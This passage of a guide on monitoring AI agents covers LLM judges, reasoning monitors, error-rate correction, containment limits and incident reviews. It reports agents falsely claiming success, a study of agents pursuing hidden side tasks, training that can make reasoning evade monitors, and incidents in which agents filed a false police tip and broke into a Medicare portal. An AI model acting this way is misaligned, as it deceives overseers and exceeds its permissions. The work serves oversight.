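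Telemetry can reveal such a pattern if it includes the right attribute and someone thinks to group the runs by it. Suppose the refund agent approves 70% of doubtful complaints from one region and 60% from another. Each refusal may seem reasonable to a reviewer who reads it alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 350 doubtful complaints from each region. If it kept a random 5% of its runs, it would need to receive about 7,000 from each.

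Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the agent had treated anyone unfairly, because customers in the second region might send weaker complaints. To check, the company would need staff to judge a sample of complaints from both regions without seeing the agent's decisions or where the customers live.

To detect some harms, the company also has to know what would have happened without the agent. If customers gradually stop complaining because they expect the agent to refuse, its traces will show fewer refusals, which will look like an improvement. The company could check for this by sending a random group of customers to human staff for several months and comparing how often each group complains.

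## Can another model find the failures by reading traces?

People catch many silent failures by reading what an agent did, but no team can read 100,000 runs a day. Many companies therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads another model's run and grades it. The judge reads the same trace a person would, so it can only find failures that leave evidence there.

### How monitoring products run a judge

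The main products work in much the same way. For the refund agent, the process might be:

1. An operator writes a question for the judge, such as "Did the agent refund the order named in the complaint?", and specifies which answers count as a pass.
2. The operator chooses which runs to grade. LangChain lets operators select runs that used a particular tool, and gives the example of grading 10% of traces to control costs.
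3. The product waits for the run to end. Datadog's *Trace-Level Evaluators* explains that its software waits until three minutes have passed without a new span, then gives the judge every span in a single prompt. Any spans that arrive later are left out.
4. The judge returns a verdict, often with its reasons, and the product attaches this to the trace. Engineers can then search for failed runs or set an alert on the pass rate.

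Judges can also grade single steps. *Evaluate Individual Operations* (Marlies and Hassieb, 2026) announced this feature for Langfuse, which had previously graded only whole traces. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* recommends ordinary code for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a required field is present, and judges for qualities that require understanding language. Microsoft has connected its agent evaluations to Azure Monitor, so the results appear alongside data about the rest of a customer's systems.

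Grafana's default settings can leave the judge without the evidence it needs. According to *Configure evaluators and evaluation rules*, a new judge gets a compact transcript by default, without the arguments and results of tool calls. Unless the agent's reply mentioned the order number, that judge couldn't distinguish a refund on order 1067 from one on order 1042. A detailed transcript includes both the arguments and the results, but Grafana limits transcripts to 32,000 bytes, about 8% of a 400 KB coding run.

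A spending limit can also stop a judge. LangChain pauses a judge that reaches its weekly limit until the following Monday, so a busy week may end with several days of ungraded runs.

### Advani's test of judges and classifiers

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges can detect false successes, such as the refund agent's claim that the money for the headphones was on its way. The study used runs from two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for a simulated airline, shop and telecom company, and a program compares the final state with the correct one. In AppWorld, agents write code to do tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and music.

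Of the 9,876 tau2-bench runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the state independently, which may explain the low share, but telecom had only 15 false successes and differs from the other two in other ways. The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

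AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their language. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8%. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never reported failure.

Advani measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. On tau2-bench, this is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 is worse than chance.

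| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor had to tell apart | False successes and real successes | False successes and admitted failures |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple classifier, on tasks it had not seen | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The tau2-bench judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani tried five prompts with each, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Giving three of the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help.

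The classifiers were much simpler than the judges. They counted words and pairs of words in the agent's messages, or calls and pairs of calls in AppWorld, and learned which ones tended to occur with false success. A classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

### What misled the judges

Advani argues that judges treat confident language as evidence that a task is done. The judges rated failed runs as more successful when the last message claimed completion than when it admitted failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved its best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the last message.

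The judges still favoured false successes over honest failures when Advani removed the last message or everything the agent had said, so confident language can't be the whole explanation. Honest failures may look less complete, for example because the agent stopped before making any changes.

The AppWorld result is weaker evidence against judges than it appears. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that test had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored an AUROC of about 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 is also less useful than it looks, because it separated failures that the agent admitted from failures that it didn't. An operator could do that by reading the agent's "success" or "fail" record. Telling false successes from real ones is harder, and only the tau2-bench test addresses that problem.

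Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. These figures aren't directly comparable. The reported precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's set could find at most 22% of them. But the judge still did poorly, because flagging runs at random would have found 10%.

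Advani identified false successes by phrases claiming completion, so every false success contained one, but real successes didn't have to. The classifiers could have used this difference to tell the two apart. When Advani retrained a classifier without the last messages, its AUROC on a random split of the runs fell only from 0.934 to 0.924, so the classifier probably wasn't just recognising those phrases. A stricter test would compare false successes only with real successes that also claim completion.

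Classifiers need labelled examples from the domain they will monitor. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.83. Even within the training domain, half the runs flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms.

The study's judge models are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the 0.65 ceiling describes those models and prompts rather than judges in general.

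### Judges with a written procedure

A much weaker model did well on a different test. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk that gives refunds and generated 100 correct runs from a fixed script. Another 300 runs each contained one planted fault, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible.

The judge was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from 2024. Mohammadi gave it the desk's written procedure and told it to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi tested this by adding one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge flagged one of the four promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

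The same model also graded the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's reply. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs with the same replies just as often. Those flags therefore don't show that it detected the faults, and a test of a judge with planted faults should also include the correct version of each run.

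Mohammadi's test is easier than live monitoring because every correct run followed the same script, while real agents vary their steps. Mohammadi also tried a simple rule that required the script's order, and it flagged 27 of 47 otherwise acceptable runs by a real agent. A judge may make similar mistakes. The test also had only 100 correct runs, so the judge's actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would be far too high where failures are rare.

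A company with a clear written procedure should still give it to the judge. The judge can use the trace to check whether the agent verified eligibility before issuing a refund, but may need other records to determine whether the agent succeeded.

### Judges that can check the system

Judges are more accurate when their input shows the state of the system. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones, where screenshots show much of what changed. On five benchmarks, a judge chosen for its results on the other benchmarks was 86% to 92% accurate. Judges sometimes marked a run as a failure when the agent had completed the task but the change, such as a deletion from a database, wasn't visible on the screen.

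A judge can also use tools to look for evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the final state of each task and let judges inspect files, query databases or search the web. It scored judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives the judge finds.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
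| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools | 75.1 | Not tested |

Both models gained more from access to the system than from longer reasoning. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning effort and 73.8 with high effort.

The gains were smallest on database tasks, which are the most similar to refunds. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 65.5 to 67.3 and DeepSeek's from 66.3 to 72.7. If half the runs were successes, a judge that approved every run would score about 67, so even with tools these judges were not reliable enough to verify refunds on their own.

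Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured the value of this evidence more directly. Their agents answered counting questions using a service that sometimes ignored part of a query but still returned a success code. Without protection, the agents gave a wrong number in 74.0% of the faulty runs.

They used extra queries to detect the fault. Suppose an agent asks how many complaints from March concern damaged goods. A program can also ask for the number of March complaints that don't concern damaged goods, and for the total number of March complaints. The first two numbers should add up to the third. If the service ignores the "damaged" condition and answers 300 each time, the first two add up to 600 instead of 300, which shows that there is a fault.

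A judge that could block answers left 70.8% of answers wrong when it didn't see these extra queries and 6.1% wrong when it did. With the queries, it also flagged 13.9% of runs that had no fault, which would be thousands of false alerts a day for a busy agent. A program that applied the arithmetic rule and withheld any number that failed left 1.7% of answers wrong. A company doesn't need a judge to interpret the evidence when a fixed rule can settle the question.

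### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may discover an intention that doesn't show in the agent's tool calls. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning of agents that had a hidden side task. Access helped when an agent mentioned the side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its actions. The study still relied mainly on actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect why the agent acted.

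Mohammadi cites earlier research in which monitors that read reasoning far outperformed those that saw only actions and outputs. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites evidence that training a model against such a monitor can produce reasoning that evades it. It also reports that monitoring works less well when a hidden influence mostly affects the final answer instead of the steps leading to it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that even readable, faithful reasoning is useful only if it helps a monitor detect dangerous behaviour.

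In a false success, the agent's reasoning may repeat its mistake. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest share of false successes, used its reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. If the refund agent misread 1067 as the order in the complaint, its reasoning would probably contain the same misreading. Reasoning is more helpful if the agent noticed a problem and carried on anyway. For example, it might have written that it couldn't find order 1042 and would refund a similar one.

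Operators also have to make sure the judge receives the agent's reasoning. Grafana's transcripts replace it with a marker, although an operator can add the reasoning from a single model call separately.

### Correcting a judged failure rate

The share of runs that a judge flags isn't the share that failed, because the judge misses some failures and flags some good runs. An operator can correct for this with two measures of the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of failed runs that it flags, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of good runs that it passes. If *p* is the true failure rate and *q* is the share of runs the judge flags, then:

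*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

The first term is the failures that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to their use here.

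Suppose a judge flags 4% of the refund agent's runs and has a sensitivity of 0.70. The true failure rate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate | Failed runs in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.3% | 4,300 |
| 0.98 | 2.9% | 2,900 |
| 0.97 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 0.96 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.95 | −1.5% | Impossible |

With a specificity of 0.96, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A negative estimate means at least one of the three inputs is wrong, perhaps just by chance. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. With a specificity of 0.97, raising the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the estimate only from 1.5% to 1.3%.

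A judge's mistakes are a problem for service level objectives based on its scores. If a judge has a specificity of 0.97, even a perfect agent will pass only 97% of the time and miss a 99% target. *Set up and monitor online evaluation* explains that Grafana can recommend a target once a judge has produced 50 scores in 28 days, and that it shows the current pass rate beside the target. That pass rate includes the judge's mistakes, so an operator who accepts a target close to it may be building those mistakes into the objective.

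### How many runs people have to label

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the runs the judge has graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a judge that compared comments from scientific reviews. On a labelled set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its measured specificity was 96.8%, but with only 94 examples the true figure could be from about 91% to 99%. If a judge with the same results flagged 4% of the refund agent's runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 4%.

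Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. The next table applies it to the refund agent's judge, with a specificity of 0.97 and a true failure rate of 1.5%. The figures assume that the judge grades a very large number of runs and that the operator already knows its sensitivity. The last column shows what the operator would get by ignoring the judge and having people label the same number of random runs.

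| Runs that people label | Approximate 95% margin with the judge | Approximate 95% margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.9 percentage points | ±2.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.6 points | ±0.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 points | ±0.2 points |

Human labels alone give the better estimate, because even a small uncertainty about the judge's false alarm rate is large compared with a 1.5% failure rate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, this judge would be worth using here only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.4% of good runs. Judges are more useful when failures are common, but when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, none beat human labels alone. One judge did on another benchmark.

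*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that another method, PPI++, was more stable when judges were poor. PPI++ starts with the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of runs in the sample than in the full set. If the judge is uninformative, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. In the refund example, the best possible adjustment would reduce the number of labels needed by only about a sixth.

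A judge can still help find failures to investigate or detect a sudden doubling in the share of flagged runs. But a change in that share may come from the judge rather than the agent. Fiedler measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same judge accuracy figures for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

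The operator needs new labels whenever the agent's model changes, and after any change to the judge's model, its prompt or the transcript it receives. Grafana warns that one of its updates changed the input some judges receive, so scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

Datadog suggests sending the runs that fail a judge's test to human reviewers and using their corrections to improve the judge's prompt. This reveals false alarms but not failures the judge missed, so an operator who wants to know the failure rate also needs reviewers to label a random sample of all runs.

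A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about 15 failures, enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity only to within about 23 percentage points. The operator can add failures found through complaints or payment records, because the correction allows failures to make up a larger share of the labelled set than of live traffic. But the judge must spot those failures about as reliably as others, and failures that customers notice may be easier to spot.

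People who label runs need more evidence than the trace. A reviewer who reads "your money is on its way" and a success code may make the same mistake as the judge, so the labels should come from the payment records wherever possible. People are needed mainly to assess what can't be checked against a record, such as whether the agent's reply promised something the company doesn't offer.

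## What can operators do once an alert fires?

Suppose a program detects that the refund agent has refunded the wrong order for 20 customers, and the program pages an engineer. The engineer has to stop the harm, repair it and find out why it happened. Site reliability engineers call these stages detection, containment, repair and review, and each is harder with an agent.

| Stage | Web service | Refund agent |
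|---|---|---|
| Detection | Error rates rise within minutes | Success codes look normal, so the first sign may be a mismatch in the records or a complaint |
| Containment | Engineers restore the previous release | Engineers stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and cancel payments that haven't gone out |
| Repair | Most users can reload the page | Staff find every wrong refund and correct each one separately |
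| Review | Engineers reproduce the fault and write a test for it | The same complaint may not produce the same mistake again |

Restoring the old prompt stops new wrong refunds but doesn't recover the money already sent. Staff can restore an overwritten address from a backup, but they can't reverse a deletion if no backup exists. After a wrong email, they can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. To correct anything, staff need a complete list of what the agent did, which is another reason to keep an action record for every run.

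Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If it has cancelled a customer's replacement headphones but not yet issued the refund, the customer gets neither. Staff should therefore take over unfinished runs. Ending the agent's program may not be enough, because a script it scheduled can keep running. Revoking the agent's credentials stops the script from using them.

### Three hundred actions before anyone responds

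An agent that takes 20 actions a minute takes 300 in the 15 minutes before a person responds to a page. The time needed to detect the problem adds to the total:

actions before the agent stops = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to respond)

| What stops the agent | Time after the problem starts | Actions by then |
|---|---|---|
| A person, if the alert fires at once | 15 minutes | 300 |
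| A program that checks the records every minute | Up to 1 minute | Up to 20 |
| A limit of 50 actions per run | At most 2.5 minutes | At most 50 |
| A check before each action | None | None, if the check recognises the problem |

Only some of those actions may be harmful. In the earlier example of a faulty prompt, the million-run agent refunded the wrong order in 3% of runs, and the alert fired after 29 minutes, by which time 20 customers had received a wrong refund. If operators took another 15 minutes to stop the agent, about 10 more customers would receive one. If the payment system held every refund for an hour, staff could cancel all 30, because even the earliest would still be on hold when the agent stopped at 44 minutes.

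### Limits that act before the next step

A budget alert notifies someone when spending passes a threshold but doesn't block further spending, as a budget limit would. In 2020, the start-up founder Sudeep Chauhan described testing a web-scraping program on Google Cloud with a budget of $7. The program called itself repeatedly. The budget only sent notifications, and billing data lagged behind usage, so the charges came to about $72,000. An agent that keeps calling a model can run up a bill the same way, so operators should check whether a product's "budget" setting blocks spending or only sends alerts.

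A limit also has to account for simultaneous runs. Suppose the refund agent may pay out $1,000 a day and has already paid $900. If ten runs check the total at the same moment, each finds $100 left and pays $90, which brings the total to $1,800. The payment system can prevent this by reserving the money for one refund before it checks the next against the limit.

A step limit ends a run that has taken too many steps. The refund run made four model calls and three tool calls, so a limit of 15 steps would leave room for a complicated complaint and still stop a loop. The limit wouldn't have prevented the refund on order 1067.

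A circuit breaker cuts an agent off after repeated failures. In Microsoft's draft specification, each failure adds one to a count, each success subtracts one, and the breaker opens when the count reaches five. It opens after five runs if every run fails, and after 30 on average if half of them fail. With the faulty prompt, 3% of runs fail, so the breaker would take about 39 million runs to open, or more than three years for the million-run agent. This kind of breaker suits outages, but operators need a rule based on the failure rate to catch subtler problems.

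Microsoft's circuit breaker stays open until a person closes it. This is safer than an automatic restart because a minute's pause won't fix the faulty prompt.

Operators can also narrow an agent's permissions instead of shutting it down. They could turn off the `issue_refund` tool but leave `find_orders` on, so the agent can still collect details for the staff who take over. The payment system should enforce the change, because an agent can ignore or misread an instruction in its prompt.

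Releasing a new version to a few users first limits the harm, but the company has to measure that version separately. If the faulty prompt reaches 1% of customers, it adds 0.03 percentage points to the agent's overall failure rate. That is within the 0.1% error budget, so an alert on the overall rate might never fire.

### Warning an agent or withholding the result

Software can also intervene when a tool returns a result that looks wrong. Dip and colleagues, who used extra queries to check counts, also compared warning the agent about a suspect count with withholding it. They first sent read-only queries to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one plausible mistake in a query. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, ignored a misnamed filter and reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

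For the main experiment, the researchers ran their own services rather than introduce faults into those APIs. They changed how a catalogue of 400 synthetic records answered queries. One fault dropped the last filter in a request, and another treated "and" as "or". Repeating a query gave the same wrong number. They tested seven open-weight models, and the software that ran the models' tool calls checked the counts.

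| What the software did with a suspect number | Wrong answers when the service was faulty | Correct answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 84.9% |

When agents received a warning from an earlier version of the check, they still passed on the flagged number in 64.4% of runs. That figure excludes runs without a warning, so the fairest comparison is 70.1% for warning against 1.7% for withholding. Of the wrong answers, 40% mentioned the warning, so the agents hadn't simply missed it.

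The effect of a warning varied among newer models. It cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly increased them for GPT-5.6 Luna. Withholding kept wrong answers at 1.4% or less for both models.

Withholding also blocks some correct results. When the service was faulty, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and the agents usually replied that they couldn't determine the count. Some faults break the extra queries that the check relies on, so the check can reject a correct number. In a test of six new kinds of fault, run without a model, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%.

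Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how often the service is faulty. If a quarter of tasks meet a fault, the study's figures imply that 100 tasks would produce about 68 correct and 22 wrong answers with no check. With withholding, they would produce about 64 correct and 2 wrong answers, and 34 would go unanswered. That is a better result for refunds, provided staff pick up the unanswered cases. If `find_orders` ignored the customer's name and returned everyone's orders, the agent could refund the wrong person, which would be worse than a delay.

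Retrying a request is a common remedy when a web service fails, but it is risky when the request triggers an action. When Dip and colleagues had the software send every call twice, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. To prevent duplicate refunds, a company can give each refund its own ID and have the payment system refuse a second refund with the same ID.

### Two incidents that took months to reach the victims

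Limits and checks help only with problems that someone anticipated. When an agent harms an outsider in a way no one foresaw, two delays matter. Time to detection runs from the action until the company discovers it, and time to notification runs from the discovery until the company tells those affected.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

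It is less certain when Anthropic found out, but *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to do so. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

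The other incident began on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards that public models usually have, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

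OpenAI's security team documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10.

| | Police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | July 18 | June 19 |
| Company discovered it | After about September 18 | By August 12 |
| Company told the organisation affected | October 7 | September 10 |
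| Time to detection | More than two months | At most 54 days |
| Time to notification | At most about 19 days | At least 29 days |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

The total delays are almost the same but have different causes. Most of the delay over the police tip came before Anthropic knew about it, so better monitoring would have helped most. A rule that stopped the agent from submitting forms on outside websites could have prevented the tip. At least a third of the delay over the Medicare breach came after OpenAI had documented the incident, and no monitoring tool could have shortened that part. An alert might still have prevented the breach if it had stopped the agent after its failed attempt at the first health agency.

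Recipients can also be slow to see a notification. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

Slow notification also happens outside AI companies. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 71% of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator. The delays aren't directly comparable because these reports went to a regulator rather than a victim.

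A company that runs agents should set a separate target for each delay and decide in advance who contacts outsiders. If it waits until an investigation is complete, the affected organisation may already have deleted records that would have served as evidence. The police could confirm what had happened to the tip only because the website still had it after 81 days.

### Reviewing an incident without blame

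After an incident, site reliability engineers write a postmortem, an account of what happened, what harm it did, what made it possible and what will change. A blameless postmortem assumes that people acted reasonably on the information they had. Engineers who expect punishment have a reason to leave out their own part in the incident, and the next team can't learn from what they omit.

Concluding in a postmortem that "the model made a mistake" is as unhelpful as concluding that "the engineer was careless". For the refund on order 1067, operators could more usefully ask why the payment system accepted an order that the complaint didn't mention. A check in the payment system would prevent the same error under any prompt or model, whereas a new line in the prompt might not. Such fixes mostly protect against repeats of the same failure, as Wu's review of silent failures also suggested.

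A blameless postmortem should still assign responsibility. No one can hold the agent to account, so the postmortem should record who approved its permissions and give each fix an owner and a deadline. Investigators also shouldn't treat the agent's explanation of its own behaviour as evidence.

### Why a rerun can differ

Investigators can replay a run in two ways. They can play back the stored model replies and tool results in order, which reproduces what happened but can't show what the agent would do after a fix. Or they can give the model the same input again and let it act, though it may act differently than it did in the original run.

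A rerun can differ from the original run because a model's output is usually partly random. The provider may also have updated the model, and the tools may return new data, such as an order list that now shows order 1067 as refunded. An investigator can prevent this last difference by supplying the stored tool results instead of calling the tools again, which also keeps the rerun from issuing another refund.

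One rerun therefore proves little. If a fault appears in 3% of runs, an investigator needs 99 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After a fix, 99 reruns without the fault would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%.

Redaction can spoil a rerun too. Microsoft's specification requires software to replace email addresses and phone numbers before saving a trace, so a rerun from that trace can't reproduce a mistake caused by two similar addresses.

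The specification also describes "golden traces", stored examples of correct runs that engineers compare with new ones. By default, at least 95% of the examples in a set must match for the set to pass. The comparison can flag tool calls made in a different sequence, even if that sequence is valid and leads to the right result. For an agent that varies its steps, it is better to compare results, such as which purchase it refunded and for how much.

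### Planting faults to test the monitors

Engineers can test their alerts before an incident through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure and watching what happens. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov et al., 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that does this for teams of agents and records the results with OpenTelemetry. It can delay or drop a message between agents, make a tool time out, or return a malformed reply from a model. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace, with added attributes that identify the fault.

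The researchers ran each of 30 programming tasks five times with a one-second delay to a single model call and five times without it. In a simple system with two agents, the delay added about 1.05 seconds per run on average. In ChatDev, which has more agents and many more messages, it added an average of 48.1 seconds. The median was 13.9 seconds, so a few very long runs raised the average. Some of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

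Seyedghorban and colleagues tested how faults affect the agents, not whether alerts fire. An operator can use the same method to test the monitors, but most of the faults the tool offers are obvious ones, such as timeouts. The refund agent's operator would also need to plant silent failures, using test orders so that no real money moves:

| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The payment tool times out on every call | The failure-rate alert fires and the circuit breaker opens |
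| The agent refunds a test order that the complaint didn't name | The order comparison flags the run |
| The collector stops accepting spans | The missing heartbeat triggers an alert |
| A tool returns the same incomplete answer every time | The step limit ends the run |
| The engineer on call doesn't answer | The page goes to someone else |

Monitors should not see the label that marks a planted fault. An LLM judge that finds `llmmas.fault.injected` in a trace could flag the run for that reason alone, and the operator would not learn how well the judge detects real faults.

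Operators should also check how much traffic an experiment affects before they start it. By default, Microsoft's specification applies a fault to all of the target agent's traffic for up to 30 minutes, with no condition for ending the experiment early. It is safer to begin with a test copy of the agent, then move to a small share of live runs with a rule that ends the experiment if customers are affected.

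These drills should run from the planted fault until the agent stops, including the time a person takes to respond. If that takes 44 minutes, a one-hour hold on refunds is long enough to cancel the bad ones. If it takes two hours because the on-call engineer doesn't know how to revoke the agent's credentials, the company needs a longer hold or a faster way to stop the agent.
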